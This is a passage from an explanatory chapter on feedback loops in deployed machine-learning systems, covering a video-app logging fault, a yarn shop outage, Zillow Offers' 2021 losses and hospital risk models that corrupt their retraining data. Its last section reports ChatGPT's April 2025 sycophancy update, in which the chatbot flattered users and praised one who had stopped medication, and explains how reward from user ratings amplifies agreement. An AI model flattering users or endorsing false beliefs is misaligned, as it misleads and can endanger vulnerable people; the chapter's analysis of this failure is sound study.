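Suppose a video app estimates how often users click on the cookery videos it shows them. The true rate is 10%, and the app stops showing any category whose estimate falls below 7%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model trains once a night, and that its new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the click rate in that day's log.

On Monday a fault in the joiner starts losing half of the clicks on cookery videos, so the log shows a click rate of 5%. By Wednesday morning the videos have vanished from the app, and someone notices. The engineers repair the joiner and restore Sunday night's checkpoint. They then train the restored model on the logs from Monday and Tuesday to catch it up.

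| Event | Click rate in the log | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday night, before the fault | 10% | 10% |
| Training on Monday's log | 5% | 7.5% |
| Training on Tuesday's log | 5% | 6.25% |
| Restoring Sunday's checkpoint | none used | 10% |
| Training on Monday's log again | 5% | 7.5% |
| Training on Tuesday's log again | 5% | 6.25% |

The restored model ends up with the same wrong estimate as the faulty one. The joiner now works, but the app no longer shows cookery videos, so it collects no clicks that could correct the estimate.

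An automatic check might not catch this. McGlohon recommends testing each new version of a model on labelled data before it goes live and checking incoming features for anomalies. But if the test data came from Tuesday's log, the wrong estimate of 6.25% would score better than the correct 10%, because the log recorded 5%. The engineers would need test data from before the fault, or an alarm for a sudden halving of clicks in one category.

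If they discarded the logs from both days, the model would restart on Wednesday with an estimate of 10% and stay there. If they had kept the original record of clicks, they could do better by running it through the repaired joiner to recover the missing half. But no software repair can reconstruct what users would have clicked on during the hours on Wednesday when the app showed no cookery videos.

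### A shortage that looked like a model fault

Before engineers restore or retrain anything, they need to know whether the model caused the problem. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) teaches this through a fictional case, adapted and anonymised from a real outage. The case shows how such an investigation can go, but it isn't evidence of how often the cause lies outside the model.

In the story, an online shop called YarnIt sells yarn and knitting patterns, and uses models to rank search results and recommend products. No automatic alarm has gone off, but on an unusually warm spring day, an engineer named Gabi hears from customer support that people have been complaining about "weird" search results for several days, and from finance that revenue is down.

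A broken update, a fault on the live servers or a model that had gone too long without training could each explain both reports. Gabi talks to the people responsible for each part of the system. She finds that the model's settings are stable, it has trained on new data, and its features are the same in training and live use. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 customer searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier, and find that customers have changed what they search for. Warm weather has made them want lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of light yarn has almost none left. The model can't recommend products that the shop doesn't have, so it offers odd substitutes, and customers buy less.

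Neither retraining nor a rollback would have restocked the yarn. Retraining could have made things worse, because the logs from those days contained few purchases of light yarn, and a model trained on them might have ranked it too low once the supplier delivered again. A rollback would have discarded what the model had recently learned.

Underwood notes that privacy concerns slow down real investigations, because searches can reveal private information. Gabi and her colleague looked at the searches without proper safeguards. He recommends that firms set up controlled and logged access in advance, so that engineers can examine this data quickly in an emergency.

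Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and blame a change in the world for a fault in their own software. The technical head of a monitoring company told Huyen he estimated that human error caused 80% of the drift its service detected. That is one executive's guess, but it is a reason to check the pipeline before retraining a model to fit apparent changes in customer behaviour. Underwood suggested on the podcast that if a model has trained well every day for two years and suddenly gets much worse, the infrastructure is a likely cause, and that if five teams' models get worse at the same time, it is almost certainly the cause.

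Engineers can pause training while they look for the cause. This locks the model for a few hours and keeps suspect logs out of its parameters, but any mistakes it has already learned continue to affect users. In Liu and colleagues' test on the public advertising data, updating every five hours instead of every half hour lowered ranking accuracy by 0.14 percentage points. The loss may be larger on a service where users' interests change faster. When Yu and colleagues paused updates while replaying ByteDance's own data, accuracy fell quickly, then recovered sharply at the next update.

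## Zillow Offers, 2021: buying homes before the errors showed

Zillow, an American property website, had to wait months to find out whether its house price forecasts were right, whereas a video app records within minutes or hours whether a user clicked on a recommendation. Zillow kept buying homes while it waited. In November 2021 it closed Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, because it had paid more for thousands of homes than it expected to get back.

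### How Zillow priced a home

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automated estimate of what a home is worth today. In 2018 it began buying homes for cash, repairing them and reselling them, a business known as iBuying. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), set out how Zillow arrived at an offer, as its shareholders described the process when they sued the company:

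1. An owner who liked the Zestimate for their home asked Zillow for an offer.
2. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate.
3. Computer models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.
4. Zillow made an offer based on the result.

In some areas, Zillow began in February 2021 to make initial offers from the Zestimate without a pricing expert.

Zillow found out whether it had paid the right price for a home only when it resold it. Rich Barton, its chief executive, told investors that Zillow needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead, according to Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), a court filing by the shareholders' lawyers. Zillow wanted its return on each home to stay between a 2% loss and a 2% gain, or $8,000 either way on a $400,000 home. But Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's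 median error as 7.26% for homes that are not on the market. Half of those estimates were off by more than that, or about $29,000 on a $400,000 home, even though they were estimates of current value rather than forecasts of a future price.

Errors in valuing individual homes don't cancel out, because owners decide which offers to accept. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and a model values half of them at $380,000 and half at $420,000. The model is right on average, but if the owners have a fair idea of what their homes are worth, only those with the higher offers will sell, and the firm will overpay by 5% on every home it buys. It can lower all its offers to allow for this, but then it buys fewer homes.

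### From 3,805 homes a quarter to 9,680

Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024, and early in 2021 it was behind its competitors. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that Zillow bought more than twice as many homes in the second quarter as in the first. The table combines second-quarter figures from The Real Deal (2021) with third-quarter figures from Michigan Public (2021).

| | April–June 2021 | July–September 2021 |
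|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 3,805 | 9,680 |
| Homes sold | 2,086 | 3,032 |
| Homes bought for each one sold | 1.8 | 3.2 |

In the third quarter, Zillow learned the resale price of about one home for every three it bought. The value of the homes on its books rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021, according to Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results*.

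During this expansion, Zillow earned about 5.8% on the homes it sold in the second quarter, and an executive said a good part of this came from rising house prices. The return was far outside the 2% limit, so the forecasts had been wrong, though in Zillow's favour. A firm that raises its offers in response to such a result is correcting for the spring market on homes it will sell in the autumn or winter. In November, Zillow Group (2021) told analysts it expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter.

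The business collapsed in about two weeks:

- **18 October:** Zillow announced that it would stop buying additional homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour and supplies.
- **31 October:** Analysts at the bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed many of its homes for less than it had paid. According to Hagens Berman, reports on that day and the next showed that Zillow was trying to sell two-thirds of its stock below cost.
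- **1 November:** Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) recounts.
- **2 November:** Zillow announced the closure and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Press reports put its workforce at between 6,400 and 8,000, so this meant 1,600 to 2,000 jobs.

In the closure announcement, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. That is about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. In all of 2021, write-downs came to $407.9 million, and the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax, including running costs and interest.

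### Ninety days of purchases

Suppose a firm buys 100 homes a day, close to Zillow's third-quarter average of 105. On day 1 its model develops a fault, and the firm starts paying $20,000 too much for each home. It resells every home 90 days after buying it. Before it sees a single result, it has made this many purchases:

> unresolved purchases = purchases per day × outcome delay = 100 × 90 = 9,000

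At $20,000 each, the overpayments total $180 million. The table compares this firm with one that expands during the 90 days and one that stops buying whenever it has 3,000 unsold homes.

| Day | 100 homes a day | 100 a day, then 150, then 200 | At most 3,000 unsold homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 homes, $60 million | 3,000 homes, $60 million | 3,000 homes, $60 million |
| 60 | 6,000 homes, $120 million | 7,500 homes, $150 million | 3,000 homes, $60 million |
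| 90 | 9,000 homes, $180 million | 13,500 homes, $270 million | 3,000 homes, $60 million |

Once homes start to resell, the firm doesn't need many results to detect an overpayment. Even if its profit on single homes typically varies by 10% of the price, the average profit on the first 100 resales would clearly reveal an overpayment of 5%. Almost all of the time to detect therefore comes from the outcome delay. Real homes also take different times to sell, and the most attractive ones tend to sell first, so the earliest results may look better than the rest.

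Zillow's outcome delay probably grew as it bought more homes, since each week that a home waits for a contractor adds a week to the delay. The shareholders allege that Zillow tried to save money by ordering less renovation work and paying lower rates for it, that contractors then turned down jobs, and that unsold homes piled up. Zillow reported that it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes fast enough, which pushed some sales from the third quarter into the fourth.

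### The model, the market or the managers

Barton blamed Zillow's price forecasts, telling investors that they were not accurate enough to make the business safe and that their errors had been far more volatile than Zillow expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also quotes Zillow's financial reason, which was that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, and that would take too much capital.

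Others blamed the market. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said the pandemic had broken economists' models (*Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Builder, 2021). Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* offers some support for this view. The median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. But Zillow made more than a third of all iBuyer purchases in the third quarter, so its own homes may explain part of the fall. Its competitors also kept buying after it paused.

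The shareholders blame Zillow's managers. They allege that in March 2021 Zillow started "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up with competitors, in which managers added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. They say this raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% in all markets between about June and August. In August, Zillow told investors that better pricing models had driven the growth in purchases.

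Zillow Group maintains in its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) that its models did improve, and that it later concluded from new data that they had not improved enough. There is little dispute that the overlays existed, since Zillow argued in court that it had revealed them on 9 and 17 November 2021. The two sides disagree about whether it misled investors by not mentioning them earlier.

The alleged increase of 4% to 8%, if correct, was about as large as the 5% to 7% loss Zillow expected per home, so the same homes might have roughly broken even at the algorithm's own prices. But many owners would have refused those prices. Former employees also told the shareholders' lawyers that house prices were rising faster than the models predicted, and raising offers made sense while that was true. The most likely explanation is that the models' prices were too low for a rising market, managers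 raised them by hand, and the increase stayed in place after the market had changed. Managers could not have used resale results to decide when to remove it, because those results were months behind.

The overpayments may also have affected the models, because the Zestimate uses records of past sales, which would include Zillow's own purchases at inflated prices. iBuyers accounted for only 1.9% of the market, so this feedback loop was probably weak, but it could have been stronger in cities where they were most active, such as Phoenix and Atlanta.

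No court has decided whose account is right. A shareholder sued two weeks after the closure (Real Estate News, 2026). In 2022 the district court let most of the claims proceed, but at that stage it had to assume the allegations were true. It later allowed the shareholders to sue as a group (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision without ruling on whether Zillow had misled anyone (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, 2025). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had supported Zillow's appeal. Later that month Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the lawsuit (Bishop, 2026). The settlement needs the court's approval.

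### Signals that arrive before the resale

A firm that must wait a long time for outcomes can watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in the share of owners who accept its offers, which it knows within days. A rise may mean the offers have become too generous. It may also mean the firm is making fewer offers that are far too low, which is roughly how Zillow explained its growth to investors.

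An A/B test could have helped separate these explanations. If Zillow had left the overlay off a randomly chosen tenth of its offers, the difference in acceptance rates would have shown how many purchases depended on the extra money. The test would not have shown whether Zillow could recover that money on resale.

Independent valuations test the price more directly. The firm could ask appraisers who have not seen the model's estimate to value a random sample of the homes it is buying. If its offers averaged 5% more than the appraisals, it would learn within a week or two that it might be overpaying. Zillow's pricing experts were a weaker check because they started from the Zestimate.

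However, an appraiser values a home at today's prices, so this comparison can't catch a bad forecast. Zillow could have tested its forecasts sooner by having the model predict prices one month ahead and comparing these predictions with all sales in the area, including homes it never owned. It already collected these sales records, and could also have used them to see what owners who rejected its offers got from other buyers.

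The next signal comes when the firm lists a home for resale. If it has to ask less than it paid, it knows about the loss weeks before the sale. KeyBanc's analysts could see this from outside the company. Price cuts and long waits for a buyer are also warnings, but a backlog of renovations delays all of these signals.

None of these measurements can replace actual resale results. The acceptance rate can rise because a competitor has lowered its offers, and appraisers can also misjudge a changing market. A firm therefore has to check how well each measurement predicted past resale results, and keep checking as new results come in.

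Someone also has to act on a warning. Zillow's lawyers say that analysts had pointed out its inaccurate forecasts seven times before, and that its share price did not react on any of those occasions.

### Capping unresolved purchases

A firm can also cap the number of homes it has bought but not yet resold, which limits the damage even if everyone misreads the early signals. In the worked example, a cap of 3,000 homes reduces the overpayments from $180 million to $60 million. The cap has to block the next purchase automatically, like the pre-set limits that Knight's router lacked. It should also count homes under contract, because the firm has already committed to buying them.

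The firm could use a staged release, raising the cap as resale results come in, for instance from 3,000 homes to 4,500 once 500 resales have stayed within the 2% limit. The cap limits how many homes the firm overpays for, but not how much it loses on each, so a steep fall in prices could still be expensive.

The main objection is that a cap slows growth. If outcomes take 90 days to arrive, a firm limited to 3,000 unresolved homes can buy only about 33 a day. Zillow's goal of 5,000 homes a month implied about 15,000 unresolved purchases if each resale took three months, and 30,000 if it took six. At $400,000 per home, that is $6 billion to $12 billion. A tight cap would have ruled out this plan for at least several years, while competitors such as Opendoor and Offerpad kept expanding. But the plan required Zillow to stake billions of dollars on forecasts it could not yet check, and with a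 cap, its managers would have had to confront that problem before buying the homes.

### Closing the business

Zillow paused new purchase agreements in October, but it still had to deal with the homes it had already bought or agreed to buy. At the time of the closure, it owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts for another 8,200, according to Wall Street Journal figures in RISMedia (2021). It therefore expected further losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to take over. The time to contain thus extended past the closure announcement, until Zillow completed the last of these purchases.

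Restoring an earlier version of the model would have changed only future offers. The purchases would have stood, as Knight's trades did. Zillow had to repair and resell the homes or sell them in bulk, which it expected to take several quarters. Meanwhile, it paid for taxes, utilities and maintenance. These holding costs came to $62.3 million in 2021, up from $11.3 million in 2020. Closing the business added $72.2 million in restructuring costs in 2021, mostly for layoffs.

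Zillow had also stopped buying homes in the first half of 2020, because of the pandemic, and later resumed. The 2021 closure was permanent, but Zillow retired only one use of its models. It kept the Zestimate on its website, where an estimate that was 7% too high could still mislead a reader but no longer caused Zillow to overpay for a house.

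## Hospital risk models that distort the data they are retrained on

Hospitals use risk models to change the outcomes the models predict, whereas Zillow's forecasts had little effect on what a house later sold for. If a model flags a patient as likely to die and the staff save that patient, the records show someone with dangerous symptoms who survived. A model later trained on many such records may rate those symptoms as harmless.

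### How successful treatment misleads the next model

Suppose each year a hospital admits 1,000 patients with certain warning signs, such as low blood pressure and abnormal blood tests, and 1,000 patients without them. A model flags everyone with the signs, and treatment prevents four out of five deaths in that group. At the end of each year, the hospital retrains the model only on that year's records.

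| Year | Patients the model flags | Deaths among 1,000 with the signs | Deaths among 1,000 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no model yet) | None | 200 | 50 |
| 2 (model trained on year 1) | Those with the signs | 40 | 50 |
| 3 (model retrained on year 2) | None | 200 | 50 |

In year 2, patients with the signs die slightly less often than the others, so the retrained model stops flagging them and 160 more people die in year 3. A model retrained on the year 3 records would flag patients with the signs again. The error changes direction with each retraining, as it does for the traffic app that fills a road with cars by predicting it will be clear.

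A weaker treatment distorts the data less. If treatment prevented only one death in ten, 180 patients with the signs would die in year 2, and the retrained model would still rate patients with the signs as high-risk. It would slightly underestimate their risk, which matters mostly for patients close to the alert threshold.

### The simulations at Mount Sinai and Beth Israel

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this loop with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They changed the recorded outcomes of some patients whom a model had correctly flagged, as if the alert had led staff to prevent the death or illness. In an earlier version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence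 tools* (2022), the simulated share of correct alerts that prevented the outcome ranged from 5% to 75%.

In the first scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death, simulated its use in the next, retrained it, and so on. In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later developed a new model to predict death. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also changed the data for the second model.

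The researchers set each model's threshold so that its *sensitivity*, the share of deaths it flagged in advance, was 90%. The damage therefore appeared mostly as lower *specificity*, the share of survivors the model did not flag.

| Scenario | Alerts that prevent the outcome | Specificity without the loop | Specificity with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, after the first round (Boston) | 5% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
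| Retraining, average of all rounds (Boston) | 5% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Retraining, average of all rounds (Boston) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| New model after the kidney model (New York) | 5% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| New model after the kidney model (New York) | 50% | 0.63 | 0.54 |

A fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 raises false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The decline levelled off after two or three retrainings. The 2023 paper reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, and the new model in the second scenario lost 8% to 15%. In a third scenario, the hospital used both models at once. Treatment prompted by one model changed the patient's condition and made the other model's prediction out of date, which lowered each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

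Prevented deaths alone don't seem to explain the largest of these losses. If the model flags 90% of deaths and 5% of those alerts save the patient, fewer than one in 20 recorded deaths becomes a survival. Making the alerts ten times as effective raised the average loss only from 20% to 31%. Much of the rest may come from the researchers' assumption that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as low-risk would die of neglect. These patients look healthy in the data, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must flag many more people to include them.

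### Evidence from hospitals that use such models

Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. To decide whether to retrain the model, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed staff and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025). Staff had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34.

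The researchers then simulated retraining with values based on their observations. In the simulation closest to CHARTwatch's observed performance, a patient had a 10% chance of surviving because of an alert. Each retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, although the changes added up. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. In Vaid and colleagues' first scenario, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining, even though only 5% of correct alerts were effective.

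The two studies used different models and patients, but the Toronto figures are probably a better guide to an ordinary ward, because the researchers checked what staff did after an alert. Those figures suggest a slow decline that a hospital could miss, rather than a sudden collapse. Neither study shows a model in clinical use getting worse after being retrained.

The problem also arises when a health service replaces a model by hand. Scotland uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that when researchers developed the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and may have acted on them.

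### False alarms that come true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Doctors who trust it may stop trying to cure the patient and provide palliative care instead, which aims at comfort. The patient then dies, and the next model trains on the death as if the prediction had been right.

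They simulated this with about 31,000 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital. At first, the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. When doctors followed every prediction, that share kept rising over 50 updates. The AUC stayed about the same because the updated model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, even though it placed more of them above the threshold. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the increase in wrongly flagged survivors.

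In another test, a model trained only on data up to 1997 did better than one updated every year when the loop was present, but worse when it was absent. The false-alarm rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. The main results describe a worst case, since doctors don't usually give up on a patient because of a computer's prediction, and not every patient who gets palliative care by mistake dies.

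The effect of updating a model more often depends on whether the firm or hospital keeps its old training data. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared updates after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new cases, using data on people's incomes. The frequency made no significant difference when the training set included all the old data. When older cases were discarded, frequent updates did more damage, because corrupted records soon made up a larger share of the remaining data.

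### Why accuracy figures mislead

In the worked example, 20% of the patients with warning signs died in year 1. In year 2, only 4% of those the model flagged died, so 960 of its 1,000 alerts looked like false alarms. The model also seemed to miss a larger share of deaths, because it would have flagged 200 of the 250 people who died in year 1 but flagged only 40 of the 90 who died in year 2. A manager who saw these figures might switch off or retrain a model that had helped save 160 people.

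In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how treating more patients can make a model's accuracy appear to change when it hasn't. When the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%.

The palliative-care loop has the opposite effect. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would die whatever the doctors did and 40 would survive with treatment. If all 100 get palliative care and die, all the model's predictions appear correct, although treatment would have saved 40 of the patients. Adam and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the model's apparent sensitivity has risen sharply since it went into use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that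 a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that if it ranks patients by risk less accurately after deployment, it may be helping them.

Hospitals often test a new model in a *silent trial*, in which it makes predictions that staff don't see. This can reveal an inaccurate model, but Adam and colleagues point out that it can't reveal either loop, because the model doesn't affect treatment until staff see its predictions.

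Tracking total deaths is not enough either. Deaths may fall because of the season or a new treatment. If they don't fall, the model may still be accurate, but staff may be ignoring it or have no effective treatment to offer.

The death rate among patients the model does not flag is a better check. Ansari and colleagues show that the loop does not affect this rate if the model influences care only through its alerts. In the example, 5% of unflagged patients die in year 2. In year 3, when the faulty model flags nobody, 250 of 2,000 die, or 12.5%. The hospital can calculate this rate from ordinary records, but it does not measure false alarms, and it becomes unreliable if staff neglect patients because they have no alert.

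### Recording which patients the model influenced

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record when a prediction changes a patient's care, so that developers can leave those patients out of the training data. Suppose the hospital in the example retrained its model on data from years 1 and 2 together. The true risk for untreated patients with the signs is 20%, but the apparent risk depends on which records the hospital uses.

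| Records used | Deaths among patients with the signs | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 240 of 2,000 | 12% |
| All except flagged patients who survived | 240 of 1,040 | 23% |
| All except flagged patients | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

Colacci and colleagues tried the second option, leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that this may reduce the distortion. Leaving out every flagged patient worked best in the 2020 study by Adam and colleagues. That method gives the right answer here too, but only because the risk hasn't changed since year 1. The hospital would learn nothing new about its sickest patients, so it would not notice if a new disease or treatment changed their risk.

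Vaid and colleagues found that leaving patients out did not fully restore specificity. They also added an input marking which patients had received care because of an earlier prediction, but the model relied too heavily on it and did worse on new patients. They warn that hospitals without a tracking system would have to stop using their models until they had built one. Even a good system has to separate alerts that changed a doctor's mind from those that confirmed an existing plan. Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, because asking about every patient would disrupt the doctors' work.

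### Withholding alerts from a random group

A hospital can measure the risk directly by withholding alerts for a small, randomly chosen group of flagged patients, who still receive ordinary care. Their outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its alerts, and provide undistorted data for the next version.

If the hospital in the example withheld 5% of its alerts, the group would contain 50 patients a year, and about ten would die. That would show that the risk was far above the 4% in the records, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

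Detecting a small benefit from alerts takes many more patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a minimum for tests that assign predictions at random. If *a* and *b* are the death rates with and without an alert, the formula is:

> patients per group = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

If alerts cut the death rate from 20% to 10%, each group needs about 98 patients. If they cut it only to 18%, each group needs about 2,960. With groups of these sizes, the test would still miss the effect about half the time. A hospital that wanted an 80% chance of finding it would need roughly twice as many patients.

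The ethical objection is that some patients may die for lack of a warning. In the example, ten of the 50 patients whose alerts are withheld die, whereas about two would have died with alerts. Ansari and colleagues consider the objection more serious once staff rely on the model and its use has become the standard of care. Adam and colleagues add that, in practice, doctors may stop trusting a system that treats two similar patients differently.

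Withholding alerts can be defended before a trial, because nobody yet knows whether they help, and false alarms can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. This argument is no longer persuasive once there is good evidence of a benefit. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary results from a randomised trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' records, in which deaths fell by 35.6%. If that result holds up, withholding those alerts just to monitor the model would be hard to defend.

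A second reply applies when a hospital can't treat everyone. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) give the example of follow-up calls that aim to prevent readmissions. Pausing the calls to test the model would leave staff idle, whereas choosing patients at random keeps the number of calls the same. Some higher-risk patients would still miss out on calls that went to lower-risk patients. Chen and colleagues also reduce the number of patients a trial needs by using data from both treated and untreated patients. They estimate each patient's risk without treatment and reweight the treated group accordingly. In their tests, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

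Future patients matter too. In the example, withholding alerts causes about eight deaths a year, while the faulty retraining causes 160. But this justifies withholding alerts only if the hospital has no safer way to avoid the faulty retraining. The case for withholding them is strongest when a model is new and its benefit uncertain. When the hospital later replaces a proven model, it can avoid withholding alerts by giving half the patients alerts from the old version and half from the new one. This shows which version leads to better outcomes, though not what would have happened without any alerts.

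### Adjusting for treatment, or leaving the model alone

A hospital can also estimate how many deaths the extra treatment prevented and add them back to the data, instead of withholding alerts. In year 2 of the example, 40 flagged patients died. If the hospital knows that treatment prevents 80% of deaths, it can calculate that 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 would have died without it. But if it wrongly assumes 70%, it gets 40 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 133 and underestimates the risk by a third.

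Ansari and colleagues' version of this method recovered the model's true accuracy in simulations. The method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors tend to treat sicker patients. The estimate is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that they do. Adding treatment to the model as an input can worsen the problem, since the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its risk estimate for patients whom treatment has made safer.

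Chen and colleagues also note that if staff treat everyone above a fixed risk score and nobody below it, there are no untreated high-risk patients to compare with. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes comparing patients just above such a cutoff with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes shows the effect of assigning treatment by the score. The comparison does not require staff to deliberately withhold alerts, but it reveals little about patients far above the cutoff.

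A hospital can also keep its model locked instead of retraining it, but this sacrifices some accuracy. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over six years of records, the AUC averaged 0.875 without updates and 0.893 with retraining every six months. In Vaid and colleagues' first scenario, the loss from one bad retraining was more than four times that gain, but in Toronto the loss and gain would be similar. Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital before putting a model into use, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

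If a retrained model performs worse, the hospital can temporarily go back to the earlier version. But the altered outcomes stay in patients' records and can mislead any model later trained on them, including models for other diseases.

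## ChatGPT, April 2025: an update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. It withdrew the update within five days. OpenAI's records of what users liked may have been accurate, but users sometimes liked replies that were bad for them. The hospitals' records, by contrast, became misleading because staff acted on the model's predictions.

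The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Researchers call the fault *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them even when they are wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes more serious reports, such as one in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

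### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company makes a new version of GPT-4o. It had released five major updates since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks, so this loop ran far more slowly than those of the video apps. Each update involved three steps:

1. OpenAI started with a model that had already learned from a large amount of text.
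2. It trained the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models.
3. It had the model answer many prompts, scored the answers with several reward signals, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is reasonable to train on, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

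OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Its engineers often test such changes separately and then combine them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose an honest reply normally scores 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 1.2 points. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 1.8 points. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.6 points, and training starts to favour it.

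OpenAI has not published the real weights, so outsiders can't check this explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report a simpler version, in which OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Even a small lead in the score can change a model's behaviour a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, their result reduces to this:

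> odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

The score gap is the agreeing reply's score minus the correcting reply's score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that before training, the model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the gap is 1 point. Training raises the rate to about 40% if β is 1 and about 65% if β is 2. If the correcting reply scores 1 point higher instead, training with β at 1 lowers the rate to about 8%.

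Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in publicly available *reward models*, programs that predict which replies people will prefer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates, the chosen replies agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

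They also suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. An independent rater would not always share that person's mistake.

### Why OpenAI's checks missed the fault

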